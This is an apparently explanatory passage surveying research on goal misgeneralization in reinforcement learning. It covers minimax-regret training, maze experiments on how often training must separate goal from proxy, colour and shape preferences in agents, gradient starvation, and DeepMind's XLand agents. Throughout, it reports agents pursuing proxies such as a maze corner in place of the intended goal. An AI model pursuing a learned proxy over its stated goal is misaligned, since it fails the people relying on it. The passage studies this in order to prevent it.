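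Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected value, the average of V over a fixed distribution of training levels. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the policy's largest regret across all levels.

Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and lies at the end in 990 of 1,000 training levels and somewhere else in the other 10. One agent seeks the coin and always gets it. Another seeks the coin but fails 2% of the time in every level. A third always reaches the end and, for simplicity, never hits a coin by accident on the way.

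| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any level | Average reward if the coin is never at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Seeks the coin, fails 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Runs to the end | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that runs to the end earns a higher average reward than one that seeks the coin clumsily. An agent that has learned to run to the end can gain only 0.01 per episode by switching to the coin, the same one-percentage-point gain that came from reading the instruction in the blue-carpet rooms. Clumsy coin-seeking is far better when the two policies are compared by their largest regret.

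The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy in every level, because doing so loses no reward where the two goals agree and at most 1 where they differ, for an average loss of at most α. If a share β of levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than C reward on each, its average reward there is more than βC below the best possible.

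This proves only that such a policy is good enough to pass, not that training will find it. The theory's definitions also imply that any positive share would be enough if training were perfect (ε = 0), because the best policy on average must be the best in every level that can occur.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Suppose training stops at a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum. If the agent can observe everything about a level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε on every level, and so also on average over the levels it meets in use. This holds whatever the share α. With ε = 0.02, the clumsy coin-seeker in the example meets this standard and the agent that runs to the end doesn't. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy can be within ε of optimal under every change of distribution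 only if it meets the standard.

"Every level" here means every level the training program can generate. If it can't generate a room with the lamp off, the theorem places no limit on what the agent does in such a room. The paper also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, although the reward's designers may have thought least about these rare cases.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide a prize in one of two closed boxes and the agent can open only one. No policy can keep its largest regret below 0.5 in those levels. An agent that misses the coin 40% of the time in the other levels then meets the minimax standard just as well as one that never misses it.

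*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed in theory and in experiments that this can stall training. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound, the program that selects levels keeps choosing those where no further improvement is possible. The paper proposed a stricter objective, which only some minimax-regret policies satisfy, and an algorithm for it called ReMiDi. In the experiments, agents trained with ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

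Maximizing the worst-case reward works badly because the lowest rewards come from levels that nobody can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested this method. In most runs, about 80% of the levels that the program kept for training were unsolvable mazes, whereas only about 18% of the mazes it generated with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Minimizing the worst-case regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve.

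### Three mazes at different doses

The paper's experiments used small grid mazes based on those of Langosco and colleagues. For each maze type, one generator made levels where the goal and proxy mostly agree, and another made mostly levels that distinguish them. The share of training levels from the second generator ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents learned the intended goal under domain randomization, which draws training levels at random.

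| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish in separate random places | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

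Below these shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels and scored well on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they were not merely incompetent. Training in the corner maze lasted 200 million steps, with 128 steps per maze, so the agent saw about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of these had the cheese in a random place, and the agent still learned to go to the corner.

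Longer training helped a little, which fits the theory if longer training makes ε smaller. In the dish maze, agents trained at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

The regret-based methods are a type of unsupervised environment design. A program keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps. In one, it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret in each. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels, mostly those with the highest regret, and updates the estimates. The program keeps only high-regret levels in the store.

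If an agent always runs to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have high regret. These mazes fill the store, and the agent trains on them until it learns to go to the cheese, without anyone having to specify the proxy.

Prioritized level replay, the simpler of the two methods tested, can only reuse levels that have already come up (a version of it also chose tasks for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent). The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to levels, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point, so one useful maze can yield many similar ones.

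To estimate regret, both methods need a value for the best possible reward in a level. The paper compared a practical estimator, which used the best reward the agent had earned in that level, with an "oracle", which calculated the true maximum by finding the best route through the maze. That calculation is possible in a small grid but rarely in realistic environments.

In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the generator's output, and some methods worked at lower shares. Random sampling needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the corner-maze generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes in the run. Runs with the regret-based methods took roughly twice as long as those with random sampling, because the program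 has to try out extra levels to estimate regret.

### Where regret-based training still failed

The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. A program can't select a level that has never come up, and the edits in the main experiments never turned a usual level into a distinguishing one. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%. This is encouraging, though those edits supplied exactly the kind of variation the training levels lacked.

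ACCEL had a different weakness in the keys-and-chests environment, where it did worse than random sampling when it used the practical estimator. The mazes that separated the goal from its proxy had few chests, so an agent was unlikely to do well in one by luck. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one. Its best reward so far equals its usual reward, so its estimated regret is zero, even though an ideal agent would open all three. ACCEL then passes over the levels that would be most useful for training. This problem is serious for harder tasks, where an agent is even less likely to reach the best outcome by chance.

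The experimenters tested agents in one maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and higher shares generally produced agents that could find the cheese in more positions, but some successful agents still failed to find it in particular positions.

How often training had to separate the goal from the proxy also depended on how prominent the proxy was in the agent's input. In the dish maze, the input included the cheese's position once but the dish's position in six identical layers. The experimenters added the copies to produce a clearer failure. With a single copy, all methods, including random sampling, were fairly robust even when training rarely separated the two. Extra copies made random sampling much more prone to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The shares in the table come from particular mazes and inputs, so a designer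 can't assume that 1% or 10% would be enough for another task.

### From one fixed goal to many stated ones

In all these dose experiments, the researchers knew the proxy in advance, and they needed to know it to set the share of levels that separate it from the goal and to build the test. A designer who hasn't thought of a proxy doesn't know how often training contradicts it. Regret-based selection can help with an unknown proxy, but only if the level generator happens to vary a feature that separates the proxy from the goal.

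The agents also had one fixed goal and no goal input, so the results don't show whether an agent would use an instruction. The mathematics extends to instructions more easily, because an instruction can be treated as part of the level. A blue-carpet room with a request for the cube is then a distinguishing level, and an agent that fetches the sphere there has a regret of 1. If the generator can produce that pairing, a program that selects for regret should keep selecting it until the agent fetches the cube.

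With many goals, though, the overall share of distinguishing cases isn't enough to describe the training, because each goal can have its own proxy. Suppose training covers 1,000 equally common goals, and 1% of all episodes are distinguishing cases, all involving the same 100 goals. The share is then 10% for those goals and zero for the other 900. An agent that learned each goal separately could end up pursuing a proxy for each of the other 900, while one that learned from the first 100 to do whatever the instruction names might need no distinguishing cases for the rest. The case for goal diversity depends on agents generalizing across goals in this second way, which an experiment with only one goal can't test.

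## Experiments on which features steer an agent when training leaves the choice open

When two features predict reward equally well, small experiments can show which one an agent relies on, because researchers can train hundreds of agents with little compute and then give each one choices that never came up in training.

### Goals that the input cannot state

Dorn and colleagues' agents had a goal input that could specify only some of the goals. The researchers often could not explain why an agent pursued one goal rather than another. They used the term "implicit goal conditioning" for the idea that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues.

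Suppose a goal input can name a colour but not a shape. The agent is told "purple" in rooms that contain a purple sphere and a purple cube, and over many rooms it brings the sphere half the time. It might be choosing at random, or it might always take the purple object closer to a wall, in which case the distance to the wall acts as a second, unintended goal input. Running the same room many times would separate the two explanations. An agent that chooses at random would bring each object about half the time, while one that chooses by distance would bring the same object every time, as long as the objects started in the same places.

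The evidence for implicit goal conditioning is thin. The study was submitted to the 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which asked for two-page papers or five-minute videos, and it presents the idea as an attempted explanation. Choices that look inexplicable could also be partly random. Two larger studies of agents without a goal input give a better idea of which features can act as implicit goals.

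### Colour channels and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek found that the line was invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time, because the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. Some of the agents' apparent preference for yellow may therefore have come from not seeing the line.

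Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and training levels. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new levels with two objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

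Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents probably differed in how they detected yellow, not in whether they had learned "line" or "yellow". The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect the yellow training target in either the red grid or the green one, and both work equally well in training. On a black background, a green line looks exactly like that target to an agent that uses only the green grid. An agent that uses only the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem.

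To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds. Agents that chose a green line over a red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the colour grids explain much but not all of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about both colour and shape.

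Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because this line appears in only one grid. But the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, a result that also remains unexplained.

To look for rarer outcomes, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines on offer appeared in a single grid. A strong preference over 1,000 levels is too large to be sampling error, although a search through 512 agents and 11 pairs of objects is bound to find some oddities, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute one agent's slightly circular preferences to chance. A designer who trained only one agent could not have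 known whether it was unusual without running these tests.

Adding the instruction "yellow line" to this training wouldn't have solved the problem, because an agent could learn to associate those words with a signal in the green grid. Adding other goals could help. If the same rooms also contained green lines, and the agent were sometimes told to find them, it would have to compare the grids to tell yellow from green. It still wouldn't need to learn what "line" means until it encountered a gem of the same colour.

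### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young studied whether an agent's training history predicts its choices. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, either red or black, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They later trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained an object with no effect on the reward.

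For the tests, they added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A score difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. No set of scores would fit erratic or circular choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs that had a clear one, although training had not required the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar objects.

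Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, although this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. In the experiments with lines and gems, colour had mattered more. Whether shape or colour matters more therefore seems to depend on how the objects are drawn and how the network processes them.

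Preferences from the first training stage often lasted through the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more objects, and because they had no goal input, no one could tell them which one to pursue.

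### How an early goal can crowd out a later one

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. In this model, an agent assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and then stops. The object's features share the increase in proportion to their salience, which is how readily the network learns to value them.

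The table applies a simplified version of the model to red crosses and red diamonds. This version uses the saliences that Brown and Young fitted to their agents (8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds), ignores interactions between features, starts all values at zero, and sets the value of a fully learned goal to 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
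| Red cross | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

An agent that has learned to seek red diamonds already values red at 0.56, so when it starts training on red crosses, it needs only another 0.44 to value them fully. The cross shape gets about two thirds of this increase and ends up at 0.29, less than half the value it would have if the agent had trained only on red crosses. The diamond shape keeps its value of 0.44, since nothing in the second stage lowers it. Brown and Young also found that when two goals shared a feature, their agents valued the shared feature more and the new feature less.

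The full model uses 57 fitted numbers to describe all 298 agents. Among pairs with a clear favourite, it identified the favourite 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its error was barely higher for training histories held out of the fit. A version that used only the last training goal did clearly worse, while one that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than which goals an agent has trained on.

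Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and a single random seed per training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the seed alone can change an agent's preference, so the patterns averaged over many agents are more reliable than the behaviour of any one agent.

### When the agent does have a stated goal

Brown and Young's agents had no goal input. One way to extend the model to agents that do is to suppose that an instruction adds b to the score of the object it names, and that earlier training gave the other object a lead of d. The agent then brings the named object with probability σ(b − d). If b is 3, the agent follows the instruction 95% of the time when d is 0, 88% when d is 1, and 50% when d is 3.

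Brown and Young didn't test this, and an instruction may not work by simple addition, since a network could also learn to ignore its old preferences whenever it receives one. But if instructions do work by addition, the number of goals in training matters less than whether training includes the hard pairs. An agent that has only had to choose between objects it values about equally needs just a small b. It may then fail when someone asks for a diamond in a room that also contains a cross, if the agent learned to seek crosses earlier. Pairing requested objects with other objects at random would produce these hard pairs, provided the same objects can appear in both roles.

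A stated task also leaves some choices open, and irrelevant objects can influence those. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In a layout with two paths, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time, which the experimenters interpret as a bias towards the path with the key. The task didn't forbid picking up the key, so the agent wasn't disobeying. The key influenced a choice that the goal left open, much as in Dorn and colleagues' proposal.

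### Why learning one feature can stop another

When several features predict the right answer, a network often learns the easiest one and little about the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this gradient starvation. In its experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose brightness revealed the animal. The network failed to learn to use whiskers and other useful details because they appeared much less often than the brightness cue.

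This happens because corrections get smaller as the network becomes less wrong. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the correction from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.01 once the easy feature has raised p to 0.99. A feature the network has yet to learn then gets a correction fifty times smaller from that example.

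In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. They prove that this occurs in a simplified network with two classes and two linked features of unequal strength. In one experiment, they moved the training points slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, and this made the network ignore one of its two inputs. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting fixed this.

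They also trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one set of training images, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the shapes of the digits could score at most 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained and tested on grey versions of the same images scored 73.0% on its test, so the shapes contained enough information to nearly reach the 75% limit.

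Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty for large outputs, which keeps a network from becoming too confident. This raised the test score to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes, which could now outweigh the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test images to choose the training settings, so a designer who doesn't know how conditions will change shouldn't expect the same improvement.

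The penalty also helped with a rare group in a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on the group the network handled worst. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy by 3 points. As in the maze experiments with few distinguishing levels, the rare examples contained the information needed to correct the shortcut, but ordinary training made too little use of them.

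The same mechanism could make an agent ignore its instructions. If rooms with a blue carpet almost always come with a request for the sphere, an agent can learn to fetch the sphere there before it learns to read the request. It then makes few mistakes, so it gets little further training on reading the request. If the same rooms come equally often with requests for the sphere and the cube, relying on the carpet can't reduce the error much, and the agent keeps getting strong corrections until it uses the request. Varied goals within each scene should therefore help both by limiting how well an agent can do by guessing and by keeping an easy scene cue from stopping its learning early.

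Gradient starvation may also protect an agent from some shortcuts. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that when the easiest features are also the right ones, learning them first keeps a network from picking up less reliable ones. An agent that quickly learns to find whatever object the instruction names would have little error left from which to learn a faint correlation with the lighting. But if it first learns that "purple sphere" means "go left", it could have little error left from which to learn to search for the object.

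Their theorem applies to classification, so it fits an agent that imitates demonstrated actions from a fixed list better than one that learns from reward. But a similar effect occurs in Brown and Young's model of reward learning, because training stops raising the values of features once the goal object is valuable enough. Brown and Young see the weak preferences for new features in their two-stage agents as consistent with gradient starvation.

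### When more tasks change the kind of solution

The experiments on colours and shapes trained each agent on only one or two goals. With thousands of goals, a network may learn one rule that works for all of them instead of learning each separately. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found such a change from separate learning to a general rule in small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

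Each task was a hidden list of 8 numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples of an input x and a result y = w · x + noise, and had to predict the result for each new input from the examples before it. It could do this in two ways. One was to memorize the training tasks, check how well each fitted the examples, and average them with the best-fitting tasks weighted most heavily. The other was ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w directly from the examples:

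ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains their results, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. This works for tasks the network wasn't trained on. Memorizing the training tasks gives the lowest possible error on them but does badly on new tasks, unless the training tasks closely cover the range of possible tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had memorized them. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did better on new tasks. The clearest change came at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of each task made the network more like a memorizer below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long didn't move the threshold.

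Above the threshold, the network learned a general rule even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. This supports the view that goal diversity can do more than remove shortcuts one at a time. Designers also don't need to cover every possible task. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length.

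The threshold depended on the network as well as the tasks. Weight decay, which discourages complicated solutions by penalizing large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because the added capacity allowed it to memorize more tasks. Widening the larger network had no effect. The number of tasks one network needs to generalize is therefore a poor guide to how many goals another would need.

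The experiment is also easier than following instructions in one important respect. The inputs x were drawn independently of the task, so they alone could not reveal w. An agent whose goals each come with their own room, by contrast, can identify the goal from a feature of the scene, such as a blue carpet. A large number of tasks made memorizing harder, and the network had no such shortcut to fall back on.

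The main experiments always used a noise variance of 0.25, and the ridge formula that the network approximated includes this number. A network could learn to handle any w at that noise level and still give the examples too much weight when they became noisier.

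## XLand: training on procedurally generated goals with the reward hidden

Testing whether an agent learns to do whatever its goal input specifies requires an agent that receives its goal and a large goal space; one or two fixed goals aren't enough. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained such agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the layouts and the goals.

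### The parts of a task

A task x in XLand combines a world, a goal for each of the n players, and policies for the other players:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)).

The world w is the starting state of the simulation, including its floors, ramps, lighting, objects and players. Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). There are up to three players, and each carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or "tags" an object or player, removing it for three seconds before returning it to its starting point. The co-players, controlled by π₂ to πₙ, may be trained agents, act at random or stand still. Each player receives only its own goal.

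An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. At each step the agent receives its goal, a small colour image from its own viewpoint, and readings about its movement and anything it is holding. It earns one point for every step in which the goal is true, so the maximum score is 900.

### Goals as formulas

Goals consist of conditions on the current state of the world. There are four relations: being near something (within one metre), seeing it, holding it, and being on a floor of a given colour. Filling these in with objects, players and floors gives 212 conditions, such as "hold the purple sphere", and a goal can also require a condition to be false. Conditions joined by "and" form an alternative, and alternatives joined by "or" form the goal. The reward in state s is

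r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s),

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if condition j of alternative i is true in that state and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when every condition in an alternative is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one alternative is satisfied.

One of the paper's example goals is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. If the agent is carrying the purple sphere, is far from the yellow one, and can see an empty-handed opponent, it puts the purple sphere down and walks to the yellow one, keeping the opponent in view.

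| | Carrying the purple sphere | Beside the yellow sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the purple sphere | 1 | 0 |
| Agent is near the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 |
| Agent sees the opponent | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 |
| First alternative | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| Second alternative | min(0, 1, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |

If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the reward falls back to 0.

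Even short formulas allow an enormous number of goals. For example, a goal might have three alternatives of three conditions each, drawn from 200 conditions without repeats. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose the conditions of the first alternative, and each condition can be plain or negated, which multiplies this by 8. Doing the same for the other two alternatives, and dividing by 6 because their order doesn't matter, gives about 1.7 × 10²⁰ goals. This overstates the number somewhat, because the conditions aren't fully independent. Stooke and colleagues give a figure of more than 10¹⁸.

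No agent trained on more than a tiny fraction of these. DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), reports that each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. A game assigns one goal to each player. Different pairings of games and worlds, along with different co-players, produced 3.4 million tasks.

### What pushes the agent to read its goal

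Training on many goals rewards an agent for reading the goal only if the same world comes with different goals. Stooke and colleagues generated worlds and games separately and matched them at random for the test tasks, and they proposed training tasks in a similar way. Each of these worlds contained exactly twelve objects, one for every combination of colour and shape, so an agent could not infer the goal from the presence of a purple sphere. DeepMind's figures also imply an average of at least 175 games per world, so an agent that recognised its world would still have had to guess its goal without reading it.

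The world itself may still have given the agent some information about its goal. The paper describes a function that alters a world so that every object and floor mentioned in a game is within the playable area, but doesn't state how often training used it. If an orange floor appeared mainly when a goal required one, its presence would have hinted at the goal.

The agent also can't observe its reward, so it can't use reward to find the right object by trial and error. It can recognise success only by comparing what it sees with its goal. During training, a part of the network that estimates future reward did receive the previous step's reward, but it had no role in choosing actions. The Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind trained in a later version of XLand, does observe its reward.

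XLand rewards the agent for every step in which its goal is satisfied, which adds to the pressure to use the goal input. Across k mutually exclusive goals, a policy that ignores the goal can average at most 1/k of the maximum reward, even if it has time to satisfy several goals in turn. With nine such goals, that is 100 points out of 900. But XLand's goals often overlap, and many contain negations that are true most of the time, so the real limit is higher, and Stooke and colleagues didn't measure it.

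Hiding the reward made early training difficult. An agent that happens to be in a rewarding state risks losing its reward if it moves anything, and it won't notice the loss. For the first two of five generations of agents, Stooke and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with |r_t − r_{t−1}|, which is positive only when the goal changes from false to true or back. An agent could then get more reward by repeatedly satisfying and undoing its goal, so it had a reason to find out which changes mattered.

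The network's design also helped. One part processes the images over time without receiving the goal. A goal-attention module encodes the goal and uses it as a query to select information from that part, and the policy acts on the result. The module repeats this for each alternative within the goal and estimates the reward the agent would earn by pursuing only that alternative. If an alternative's estimated value is higher than the whole goal's, the module shifts towards that alternative. This follows from the fact that, under optimal policies, a goal is worth at least as much as its best alternative, V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ).

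Another part of the network predicted which of the goal's conditions were currently true, and training corrected its predictions using the simulator's record. The agent was therefore trained directly to check its goal against the scene, in addition to being rewarded for achieving it. This design makes it easier to use the goal than to ignore it, though the network could still learn to treat all goals alike. When Stooke and colleagues replaced the attention module with a simpler network, in agents that already lacked one other component, the score on the weakest tenth of games fell by about another 30%. Some of the agents' success at following goals may therefore come from the network's design rather than from the variety of goals.

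### How the program selected training tasks

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the program tested each task before training the agent on it. It ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that chose actions at random. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored very high, the agent usually beat the control by a set margin, and the control scored poorly. For instance, it might reject any task on which the control averaged 5 points or more out of 900. Each agent in a population had its own thresholds. The program periodically replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and slightly changed the copies' thresholds.

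This filter doesn't remove tasks that a policy could solve without reading the goal. For example, if the goal is to be near the yellow cube, near the purple sphere or within sight of the opponent, a policy that always followed the opponent would earn plenty of reward. Random actions would often earn little, so the task could pass the filter. To detect such tasks, the control would have to be a competent policy trained without the goal input. Stooke and colleagues suggest using the agent's own past policy as the control instead, but that would measure recent progress rather than use of the goal.

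The filter may have created weak correlations between worlds and goals. If the purple sphere is somewhere the agent can't yet reach, the agent will fail at goals that require it, and the program will reject them. The accepted tasks in that world will then involve easy-to-reach objects more often, which a policy that ignores the goal could exploit.

However, the selected tasks changed during training in ways that made the goal more useful. From the third generation on, the tasks were more competitive, their goals had fewer alternatives, and more conditions had to change before the agent earned any reward. A goal with one alternative and several unmet conditions is rarely met by accident. Removing task selection cut performance on the weakest tenth of games by about 65%.

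### Results on tasks held out of training

The test set combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks. Training excluded all of these worlds and games, including versions of the games with the colours swapped. Stooke and colleagues compared the agent's score in each game with the best score that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve.

| | Tasks with any reward | Relative score, 10th percentile | Relative score, median |
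|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent after generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent, generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could have solved. Most of the tasks that a person could not have solved required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. But earning some reward is weak evidence that an agent used its goal, because a single step in a rewarding state is enough, and an agent that couldn't see its goal would pass through many such states as it moved around the world. The relative scores are better evidence because they require the agent to stay in rewarding states, which it can identify only from its goal.

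Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, some of them unlike anything the program would generate. The agent earned reward in 36 of them and averaged 585 points out of 900 across all 42. But the layout of these worlds sometimes gives clues to the goal. One large hill suggests that the goal is to climb it, and a sphere at the top of a slope suggests that the goal involves the sphere. Random matching removes most such clues from the generated test set.

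In capture the flag, one of the hand-designed games, each player had to bring the opponent's cube to its own base while its own cube was also there. The best agent from the fourth generation could find the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way back, while the final agent usually returned with it.

In hide and seek, the seeker's goal was to see the opponent, and the hider's was for the opponent not to see it. Neither player received the other's goal. The agents had already trained on goals that involved seeing another player, but an opponent with the opposite aim was new. The game is still good evidence that the goal input affects behaviour, because the same network played both roles. As a seeker, the final agent kept following the other player. As a hider, it moved away and often put a ramp or platform between them. Stooke and colleagues played 13 saved versions of the agent against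 one another in 1,000 worlds per pairing. Later versions were better at both chasing and fleeing, which would be unlikely if the policy ignored its goal.

Some of the failures came from features that never varied in training. When a chasm separated an agent from the object it was supposed to reach, the agent fell in and couldn't get out. The training worlds contained no such traps, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed they couldn't get trapped. This resembles the case of the lamp that was always on in training, except that here the agent still had the right goal but couldn't achieve it.

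The agent also failed to build several ramps in a row, and it couldn't lead a co-player to a particular floor even when the co-player's policy was to follow it. Another 100 million steps of training, about half an hour, on an easy version of the co-player task was enough for the agent to learn it.

### Trying things until the goal is true

One puzzle required the black cube and the yellow cube each to be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to put the three cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle. The agent gathered the cubes together, then repeatedly looked at them and moved them around. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement, looked again and left the cubes alone.

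Since the agent couldn't observe its reward, it had no external signal to stop. Its stopping at that arrangement suggests that it compared the scene with the goal. Until then, its movements looked much like random shuffling, and with only three cubes within reach, it didn't need the goal to choose which objects to move. So the run is evidence that the goal determined when the agent stopped, but not that it guided the agent's earlier moves. It was also one selected run, and an agent that shuffles objects long enough and occasionally pauses will sometimes pause at a solution.

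In other runs, the goal guided action earlier, before the agent had earned any reward. In one, the goal could be met in three ways, and the agent set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. On the way it saw a yellow sphere. The estimated value of another option, putting the pyramid near that sphere, rose sharply, and the agent changed course.

### Tagging and other learned habits

Stooke and colleagues also observed the agent tagging any player who held an object related to its goal, whatever that player intended. The agent's choice of whom to tag depended on the goal, so the goal input had an effect. But the agent also seems to have learned to treat any player holding a relevant object as a threat. That assumption was probably reliable in training, where later generations played increasingly competitive games.

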